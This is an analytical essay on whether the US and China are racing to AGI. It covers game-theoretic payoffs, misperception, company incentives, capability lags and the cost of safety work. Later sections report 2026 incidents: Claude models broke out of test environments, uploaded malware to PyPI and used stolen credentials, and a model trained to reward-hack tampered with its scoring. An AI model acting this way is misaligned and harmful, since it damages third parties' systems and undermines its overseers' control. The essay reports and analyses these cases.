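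Two teams that don't know either side's capability take full precautions, because a small cut in safety is unlikely to decide the race. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks with safety. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead lowers its safety to 0.3, which is just low enough that the second team stops trying to overtake it. The leader wins, with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

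In this model, less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. Adding teams usually increases it, but can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters greatly, because a larger group is then more likely to produce a winner that is both highly capable and careful.

The finding about information is less robust. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, trace it to the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. In their model, a lead only raises the odds of winning, by an amount that depends on how "decisive" the race is. Public knowledge then leads rivals to cut corners if they discover that they are close, and to relax if they discover that they are far apart. Corner-cutting outweighs relaxation in a very decisive race, which makes openness more dangerous than secrecy, but in a less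 decisive race openness is safer. Complete ignorance, even of one's own strength, is never the more dangerous condition, but a government usually has some idea of how strong it is.

Emery and colleagues use the same formula for the odds as Roussel and colleagues, with decisiveness equal to 1 divided by u. The two levels of uncertainty discussed above, 0.1 and 0.2, therefore correspond to a decisiveness of 10 and 5. In the simulation that Emery and colleagues plot, openness becomes the more dangerous condition when decisiveness is above about 6. That threshold would change with other inputs, but it falls between two values that Roussel and colleagues considered equally worth studying, so there is little basis for advising governments in general either to publish their progress or to hide it.

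Emery and colleagues also consider a race in which the losers' carelessness adds to the danger, as it would if several countries were running powerful AI when the race ended. This makes the race more dangerous, partly because losers tend to be less careful and partly because each side relies on the other's precautions.

All of this concerns knowledge of a rival's *capability*. Restraint in the repeated RAND game depends instead on knowing whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Inspectors who checked for cheating would probably also learn how advanced the other side was, so inspections might give two close rivals both more trust and a reason to hurry. But secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement needs, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

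Uncertainty about a rival's progress can lead a country to favour speed over safety. According to Emery and colleagues, the Manhattan Project put development ahead of safety partly because the Americans were unsure how far Germany had got towards a nuclear bomb. They cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

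### What is the United States trying to win?

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Eight months earlier, a congressional commission on China had gone further and proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The people who shaped the 2025 plan mostly had something other than a race to AGI in mind, although the two documents together suggest one.

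Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how US officials' view of the race changed. Senior officials under President Biden came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. That belief helped shape their effort to deny China advanced chips. Under President Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea that AGI would arrive soon as harmful and all but disproved. David Sacks, then the administration's AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's.

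Chip policy fits this second view. Rendall and colleagues point out that the government repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that the first AGI would decide everything would be unlikely to let its rival buy chips that could help build one.

Public spending on AI also looks modest next to corporate spending. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while American companies are putting hundreds of billions into data centres. The Pentagon figures don't cover classified work, and the Pentagon wants AI for many purposes besides AGI.

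The United States could still be racing to AGI in the RAND model's sense, even if its officials want market share and don't expect AGI to arrive. A country accelerates in that model by moving resources away from safety, whatever its motive. The Action Plan aims to remove regulatory barriers, discourage state laws on AI and speed up the building of data centres. Those policies could count as acceleration if they also reduce work on safety.

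How seriously the US government takes loss of control is harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues write that the administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned, meaning that it would do what people intended. They mention that staff cuts in early 2025 removed most federal employees working on AI, including some who worked on safety. Roussel and colleagues instead see official concern growing, and their evidence includes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, which weakens it as evidence.

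In autumn 2026, the United States and China gave mixed signs about cooperating on AI risk. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fear of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' September summit in Washington. Xi Jinping called there for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments still agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. Within a week, Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety.

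According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" as the general term for the technology. The dialogue's name therefore doesn't show that either government has adopted superintelligence as a goal.

In November the presidents met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, although neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The agreement addresses one way of losing control, letting a machine decide to strike, but a country could keep it while racing to build AGI.

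### Is China racing?

The fullest case that China isn't racing to AGI comes from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, which he wrote with the researcher Kristy Loke for The Wire China in 2025, argued that American companies were racing each other to AGI. It said that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close. China's leaders wanted AI to raise productivity and help the economy move away from low-cost exports. They had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a large state project to build it.

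Later documents mostly support this reading. China's main plan for the technology, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through industry and contains no mention of AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out. The country's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Nor has the government moved to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a state-led attempt at AGI would probably require. (The Transformer article is not independent support, since its author has written a paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh.)

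China has also taken some steps on safety. A 2024 resolution of the party leadership proposed a system for overseeing AI security. In February 2025 Chinese research institutions, with government support, launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see such steps as a sign that Beijing wants to cooperate on risk. The steps are weaker evidence that it wants to cooperate on loss of control in particular, because official Chinese concern with "security" covers much else, including the political content of what a model writes.

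Other evidence, some of it newer, suggests that China does have an interest in AGI. The five-year plan it released in March 2026 includes a commitment to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is cautious, and the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI", but the AI+ Initiative included no such commitment. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. Transformer contrasts the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI, but Alibaba's commitment makes that comparison look selective.

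China's behaviour may reflect what it can do rather than what it wants to do. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that spreading AI through the economy suits a country with fewer advanced chips and less capital, and that betting everything on scale would make little sense for such a country. If that is the reason, China could change its strategy if it had more chips. These documents also would not reveal a secret programme, though a very large one would be hard to hide.

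There is good evidence that Beijing was not running a national race to AGI in 2025, but much weaker evidence on whether it would start one if AGI looked close or the United States pulled ahead. An American government deciding whether to hold back needs to know what Beijing would do in those cases. At c = 30, it would have to be more than 80 percent confident of Chinese restraint to hold back, and evidence that China isn't racing now doesn't justify that much confidence. At c = 10, the evidence would not change its choice, because the United States would do best to race even if it knew China would be careful.

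### When each side misreads the other

A mistaken belief about the rival can produce a race that neither country wants. Suppose both countries put the shared cost at 30, so each would hold back if the other did. But each believes the other puts it at 10 and will race regardless. Both race, and each takes the other's racing as proof that it was right, because a country racing out of fear looks the same from outside as one racing out of greed.

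The psychologist Scott Plous called this situation a "perceptual dilemma" and argued in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1985) that the nuclear arms race was one, not a prisoner's dilemma. He defined the term most clearly in a later article, *The Nuclear Arms Race* (Plous, 1993). In a perceptual dilemma, both sides like mutual disarmament best and most fear disarming while the other arms. Each also believes that the other would most like to be the only one with weapons. Both sides therefore have the preferences of a stag hunt, but each thinks the other has those of a prisoner's dilemma.

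For the 1985 study, Plous surveyed the United States Senate. He couldn't survey Soviet leaders, so he used stand-ins for the Soviet elite and reviewed both governments' declarations. For the 1993 article, he asked members of the Australian and Israeli parliaments to estimate what the two superpowers wanted. This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak, because senators have good reason to tell a researcher that they would like both sides to disarm, and Australian legislators can only guess at the superpowers' preferences. Plous himself thought that American and Soviet preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War.

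It matters which of the two games rivals are playing because the same move can have different effects in each. In an experiment reported in a second paper, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1987) had people face an opponent who either carried on as usual or took a series of steps towards disarmament. Carrying on as usual kept the competition going in both games. The disarmament steps produced significantly more cooperation among people in a perceptual dilemma than among people in a prisoner's dilemma. The theory predicts this result because a conciliatory step corrects a false belief in a perceptual dilemma, but lets the other side take advantage in a prisoner's dilemma.

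Washington and Beijing could be in the same position over AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh has written that the story of China's race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If so, the United States may be responding to an imaginary rival, and China has to respond to American policy. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards.

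Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this feedback central to their case against racing. They argue that a country that races persuades its rival that racing is necessary, so predicting a race can help cause one. In 2025 they noted that governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries and anyone could download many of the leading models. They would not expect any of this in a real race.

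With their own payoffs, however, very little misperception would be enough to make a country race. They argue that a race is more dangerous and victory less valuable than its supporters think, and they revise their table so that a country gets 3 from mutual restraint, 3 from racing alone, 1 from mutual racing and 0 from holding back alone. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is technically true, because racing and restraint now tie if the rival holds back. But racing is still better if the rival races, so a country with these payoffs and the slightest doubt about its rival would race. A country with some doubt would hold back only if mutual restraint were clearly better for it than racing alone.

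A government could also make the opposite mistake: if it wrongly believed that its rival preferred restraint, it would hold back and be overtaken. At c = 30, it loses 24 by this mistake and only 6 by mistakenly racing against a careful rival. But the second loss grows to 30 if the rival races in response. Officials who consider only a single move will therefore see trusting too much as the worse error, while those who expect the rival to react may not.

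### Who makes the decision?

Companies, not governments, build frontier AI in both countries, and a company's payoffs differ from its country's. Suppose China dropped out, leaving two American companies, each with the payoffs of the original worked example. Either company would still gain 14 by racing alone. The United States as a whole would gain nothing from this, since one company's gain would be the other's loss, but it would bear the added danger.

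If the racers are five companies rather than two countries, the chance of disaster in the model by Armstrong and colleagues rises from 42 percent to 67 percent, with full information and maximum enmity. That comparison assumes companies are as hostile to each other as enemy states might be, which is surely too strong. Even so, an analyst who counts only countries could miss most of the competition.

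A race between companies should in one respect be easier to stop than a race between countries, because a government can make both companies slow down together, and no authority can do that to two countries. But the companies can influence that government, and the supposed race with China is one of their best arguments. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, the idea of an AI arms race is a critical asset for American firms because it wins them government support.

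Transformer gives several examples of people invoking competition with China to influence the government. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had launched a Manhattan Project for AGI, and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead. In its suggestions for the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Some of these people no doubt believe what they say, but the government gets its information about China partly from firms that profit when it is alarmed, so its errors probably exaggerate the threat.

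In China the gap between state and company is reversed. The government wants AI in factories and hospitals, while the heads of several leading companies want AGI. A modeller who treats China as one player would have to decide whose preferences to use. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments steer what their companies do, which would mean using the government's preferences. A safer assumption is that Beijing could probably restrain its companies if it chose to, though nobody has yet seen it try to do so over AGI.

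Governments aren't single players either. Roussel and colleagues point to the "nested games" inside a country, such as the contest between America's two parties for the presidency every four years. A president may care far more about a triumph before the next election than about a danger after it, and so act on a larger g and a smaller c than the country's own. Each president can also undo what the last one did, as happened with Biden's executive order. Even if Beijing trusted an American president to keep a promise, it would have to consider whether the next one would.

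## How much is arriving first worth, and does speed secure it?

The answers to these two questions determine g, the gain from accelerating. In the worked example, the gap between the prizes is 80 and racing adds 30 percentage points to a country's chance of arriving first, but both numbers are disputed.

### The case for a large gap

Supporters of racing usually argue that the first AGI would bring a *decisive strategic advantage*, a technological lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. They start from the premise that AGI could do AI research. It would help build a better AI, which would do the research faster still, and so on. Some writers call this process an intelligence explosion.

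A small lead could become a large one if AI speeds up research. Suppose the leader's AI makes its research ten times as fast, while a rival six months behind still works at the old speed. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made another five years' worth of progress at that speed. If the leader can turn that progress into weapons, the rival may have no way to respond.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early and influential version of this case in 2024, writing that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage and that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum collect similar statements from officials and investors. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", though the officials behind it were mostly thinking of market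 share. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. In July 2026 Amodei's company, Anthropic, urged tighter export controls to extend the American lead, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

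Much of the motive for arriving first is fear of losing. If a hostile state could dominate everyone else, coming second might be worse than a world without AGI, and the second prize, B, would be negative. The RAND model requires B to be positive, so it leaves out the case that many supporters of racing care about most. The algebra still works with a negative B. If A is 100 and B is −100, g rises from 24 to 60, and the shared cost would have to exceed 60 before restraint became stable. Chinese leaders could reason the same way about an American victory.

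### Why a lead may not last

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that arriving first would bring this kind of power. They picture AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. The advantage may depend on the size of the lead, so that an AI at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A country would then have to get far ahead, and arriving first by a few months would be worth much less. Supporters of racing seem to assume instead that at some level an AI can defeat any weaker AI, even one a single level below.

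Getting far ahead is hard if extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, because the leader then spends more to advance than a follower spends to catch up. The follower can also train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, a technique called *distillation* that requires only ordinary customer access, or it can steal the leader's model. AI companies are probably at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where a company at level 5 could stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a few months' work would get these companies to level 4. A rival about to lose could also resort to sabotage.

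The first country to build AGI may still be slow to gain military power from it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2023 study by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who looked at earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Wars depend heavily on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and even a brilliant AI might not be able to manufacture them very fast without good robots.

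Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of this is conclusive. AI might help companies secure their models, and better algorithms might let a leader pull away despite diminishing returns. They argue that an intelligence explosion would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case nobody would have a decisive advantage. That is a good reason to expect less from winning, but it doesn't show that a follower would stay close if the leader kept control. A government that trusted its own engineers would therefore still see a large gap between first and second place.

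### From a dilemma to a tie

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show the effect of their arguments by revising the payoffs twice. These are the payoffs for one country:

| Outcome | Pro-racing view | After adding the dangers | After doubting the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the dangers lowers the payoff from a mutual race but doesn't change the order of the payoffs, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. If the advantage of arriving first is in doubt, the payoff from racing alone falls to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, and racing is no longer strictly dominant.

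Their argument supports changing the payoffs more than they do. If a lead is hard to turn into dominance, losing should also be less bad, yet they leave the payoff for holding back while the rival races at 0. If that payoff rose to 1, a country would gain nothing by racing, whatever its rival did. They also subtract the added danger only when both countries race. In the RAND model, one racing country is enough to create that danger. Subtracting 1 from the payoff for racing alone as well would leave that option clearly worse than mutual restraint.

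### What the follower gains

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that arriving second can even be an advantage. A follower can see which methods worked without paying for the ones that failed. American critics already complain that China benefits in a similar way. After the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, Fedasiuk (2026) published *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*.

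Suppose a follower could copy or buy most of what AGI offers, so that B rose from 20 to 70. With x still at 0.2 and c at 10, g would fall from 24 to 0.3 × 30 = 9:

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps to baseline | 85 | 66 |
| Country accelerates | 84 | 75 |

If its rival holds back, a country now gets 85 by holding back too and 84 by racing, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. It changes to a coordination game at a B of about 67. But the advantage of holding back is so small that each country would need to be more than 90 percent sure the other will hold back before it does so itself.

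A follower also might not be able to copy AGI as it copies today's models. Distillation works because American companies sell access to their AI. A winner that kept its AGI secret, or used it to attack, would leave the follower with much less. So today's free-riding is good evidence of a high B only if the winner would keep selling access.

### How far behind is China?

A country loses less by coming second if it arrives soon after the leader, so the current gap between American and Chinese models matters. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of capability. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the highest-scoring model on that index was always American, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

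The American government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has produced newer estimates. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on cyber tasks, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It analysed the results as if the models were students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability, θ, each task has a difficulty, δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is:

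1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then looks for the American model with about the same ability. For DeepSeek V4 this was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On a scale like the one used to rank chess players, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek V4 had a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance.

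In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that another Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as an American one from the previous December, a lag of six months.

The estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some non-public ones, which makes its estimate more credible, although CAISI is hardly neutral. On one mathematics test, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78 respectively.

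This is also why percentage gaps can mislead. When the best models get nearly full marks on a test, a gap of a few points can hide a large difference on harder work. Caixin Global (2026) reported a US-China gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford's AI Index in April. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 percent in October.

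The Chinese model Kimi K3 shows how much impressions of America's AI lead can vary. It beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Given 41 software flaws to exploit, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, which the best models did in 20 cases on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. These tests covered only cyber capabilities, so they don't measure the overall lag. The blogger thezvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that it was six months, and at least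 four.

The gap may have widened since. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

| Source | Period or model | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
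| thezvi | Kimi K3, July 2026 | About 6 months (a guess) |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | Possibly up to 9 months |

These figures cover only released models. If American companies are holding back stronger models than Chinese companies are, the real lag is longer.

### What a lead of six months is worth

If AI keeps improving at a steady pace, a country six months behind would have its own AGI within a year of its rival, and arriving second would be worth fairly close to as much as arriving first. In an intelligence explosion, six months could be decisive. The measured lag is consistent with both scenarios, and it would not necessarily grow as the stakes rose. As thezvi put it, "the months are denser now", meaning that the same number of months covers a bigger difference in ability when progress speeds up.

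The RAND model gives each country an even chance if both make the same choice, but an American lead suggests the United States would be the favourite. Suppose it would win 80 percent of the time if both did the same, 95 percent if it raced alone and 50 percent if China raced alone. Against a careful China, racing would add 15 percentage points to America's chances, worth 12 with the usual prizes. Against a careful United States, racing would add 30 points to China's chances, worth 24. If c were 15, the United States would hold back if China did, but China would race if the United States held back, and the United States would then race too. A lead therefore reduces what the leader gains by racing against a careful rival, but the leader may still race because it expects its rival to.

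Nobody knows how quickly China would catch up if the United States slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that this matters more than the current lag. They divide China's AI capabilities into those it develops with its own chips, talent and data, and those it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other means. If most of China's progress is its own, it would soon catch up. If most of it comes from copying, China would slow down too, and a country that could only copy would never overtake the leader, however slowly the leader went.

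Copying therefore weakens the case for an American race, because it raises the value of second place and makes a careful leader less likely to be overtaken. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it probably contributes a lot and looks fixable, and stopping it could give American companies more time to slow down safely. But stopping it would also make second place worth less. If a crackdown cut B from 70 back to 20, g would return to 24 and the race would again be a prisoner's dilemma, unless the odds changed too.

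### Do money and chips move the lead?

American companies have far outspent their Chinese rivals without getting far ahead. Stanford's AI Index put private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion. Yet according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), China's lag has shrunk from as much as five years to a few months.

Epoch AI estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI used about 120 times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out four months later in 2025. Grok 4 scored 147 on Epoch's index and Kimi 145, a difference within the margin of error. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 with perhaps an eighth of Grok 4's computing power. Epoch labels its estimates for the two American models speculative, but even if they were several times too high, Moonshot would have caught up using much less computing power.

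The comparison supports the claim that catching up costs less than leading. It doesn't show that the American money was wasted, because a follower can save computing power by using methods that the leader paid to discover, and the United States might not have led at all without the spending.

The effect of export controls is similarly hard to judge. The United States introduced broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022, and China's lag has mostly stayed under a year since then. The lag might have been shorter without the controls, even though smuggling and later exemptions weakened them. Ahmed lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese companies, so the controls may be having more effect now that the most advanced models need more chips.

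Little of this evidence is about acceleration as the RAND model defines it. A country that buys more chips, or denies them to its rival, can improve its odds without taking anything away from safety work. In the model, x depends on how much speed a country gains by cutting that work. If safety uses only a small share of a country's researchers and computing power, cutting it might raise the chance of winning by 5 percentage points instead of 30. The table gives g for several values of x and B, with A at 100:

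| | B = 20 | B = 50 | B = 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.2 (racing adds 30 points) | 24 | 15 | 9 |
| x = 0.35 (racing adds 15 points) | 12 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| x = 0.45 (racing adds 5 points) | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

With c at 10, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only in the three cases where g is 12 or more. The dilemma would end if B rose to 50 and x rose to 0.35, but not if only one of them did.

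## Does faster development take resources from safety?

Safety work takes time and computing power from AI development, and companies consider their rivals when deciding how much safety work to promise. It is less clear how much the chance of a catastrophe would rise if developers cut this work, and the shared cost, c, depends on that increase. Abraham and colleagues assume that faster development is more dangerous, and acknowledge that countries might choose differently if it were not.

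Almost all the evidence comes from American companies, so it is a better guide to the resources safety requires than to what the US or Chinese government would choose.

### What safety work costs

OpenAI slowed down in August 2026, after some of its models broke out of a test environment and early results suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

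Automated monitors now check much of this work for signs of misbehaviour, using roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work they monitor. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not say how much of its total computing power goes to monitored work. If a quarter of it did, monitoring would add about 5 percent to the total.

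Anthropic has also given up development time for safety. In April 2026 it paused all changes to its training environments for about a month. These environments are the tasks and scoring rules on which a model practises, and Anthropic found problems in more than 10 percent of them, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer.

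These delays lasted weeks, while estimates of China's lag range from about six to nine months. A country that far behind would not catch up by skipping a few pauses, but two evenly matched countries might well see those pauses as decisive. Permanent slowdowns matter more. If progress were proportional to computing power, a 5 percent slowdown would leave a country about three months behind after five years.

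### What companies promise

In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never kept the promise, repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and disbanded the team in less than a year. The 20 percent that OpenAI now uses for monitoring does not fulfil that pledge, because it is an addition to particular work and not a share of the company's total computing power. In August 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in remarks quoted by thezvi that OpenAI had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, but he gave no figure.

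OpenAI also closed a smaller team in February 2026, as Ropek (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. The team's members moved to other jobs in the company, so the closure alone doesn't show that OpenAI was doing less safety work.

Anthropic's promises have changed more clearly in response to competition. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that from 2023 the company was committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. An executive quoted by Semafor said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

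Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stronger measures that it recommends to the whole industry. Like a player in a coordination game, Anthropic will not commit to the stronger measures alone, but has promised to try to follow them if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The July 2026 version of the policy was still in force when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

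In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage found that the 2025 policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed the companies to loosen their safeguards if rivals loosened theirs. The policies don't prove that any company had done so, but Brundage argues that companies were already cutting corners. By 2025 they typically reported giving outside testers between a few days and a few weeks with a new model. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held a model back for many months.

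Brundage accepts that better procedures explain some of this change. If they explained all of it, he argues, companies would be fixing more known or easily found problems before release. He mentions a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company had to withdraw it. This is reasonable evidence that companies are rushing, but testing time is a crude measure, because a week of well-designed tests may find more problems than a month of poor ones.

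Competition does not always lead companies to cut back on safety. OpenAI slowed its training in August, and on 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A player in RAND's one-shot prisoner's dilemma would never slow down alone. The companies may have seen more danger than that game assumes, or expected to lose little by waiting. They also had self-interested reasons to be careful, since a company whose models attack third parties can expect lawsuits and lost customers.

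### Did haste cause the incidents of 2026?

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that the company's Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case. In all four, Claude had to find a hidden piece of text on a target computer. Claude was told it had no internet access, but an outside partner had mistakenly left the connection open when setting up the test.

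In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them to get into a security company's database.

At first Anthropic saw the incidents mainly as operational failures. In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, dismissing evidence that the systems were real, and had acted recklessly to complete their task. Anthropic looked for the source of the biased reasoning in the models' training and found no single cause. The investigation did not show that haste had caused the incidents.

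More time for testing might not have prevented the misbehaviour. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of anything this serious, partly because none of its hacking tests had mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet. Repeating the same tests for another month would not have covered that situation, although the company might have used the month to think of better tests.

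Anthropic's August account provides the best evidence that haste was involved. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was building training environments faster than it could check them. Some of these environments rewarded models for cheating to get a high score instead of doing the task, which is called *reward hacking*. Anthropic wrote that flaws it had failed to remove "may have contributed" to the incidents.

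To test this idea, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own scoring and to give advice on making biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. The same model before this training behaved less badly, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

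The experiment makes it plausible that poor checking produces more dangerous AI. It doesn't measure how much danger ordinary haste adds, because Anthropic deliberately trained the model on flawed environments. Even the real break-ins did far less harm than the catastrophe in the worked example, in which a country loses twice the value of AGI.

In Anthropic's simulation of part of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic thinks changes to its training, including more work on alignment, explain the improvement. If so, AI can become safer as it advances, provided developers keep doing safety work. This is consistent with the RAND model, in which the danger comes from taking resources away from that work.

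### Does safety research need more advanced AI?

Supporters of racing can argue that slowing down does little for safety because alignment research depends on advanced AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, give two reasons to think it does. Methods that work on a weak model may fail on a stronger one, so researchers need to study systems similar to the ones that worry them. Advanced AI could also do some of the research itself, as both OpenAI and Google DeepMind have planned. OpenAI adds that releasing more capable models gradually, while strengthening safeguards, helps reveal problems early.

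If this is right, an extra year with today's models might do little for the safety of AGI, and c would be small for a country that accelerated now. But a race shortens the time available at every level of capability, including the levels just below AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models.

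Suppose a racing country spends half as long at each level as a careful country and also moves a quarter of its safety researchers to other work. It then does 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5 percent, as much safety research at each level. Help from AI researchers doesn't close this gap, because the careful country would have the same help at the same level for twice as long.

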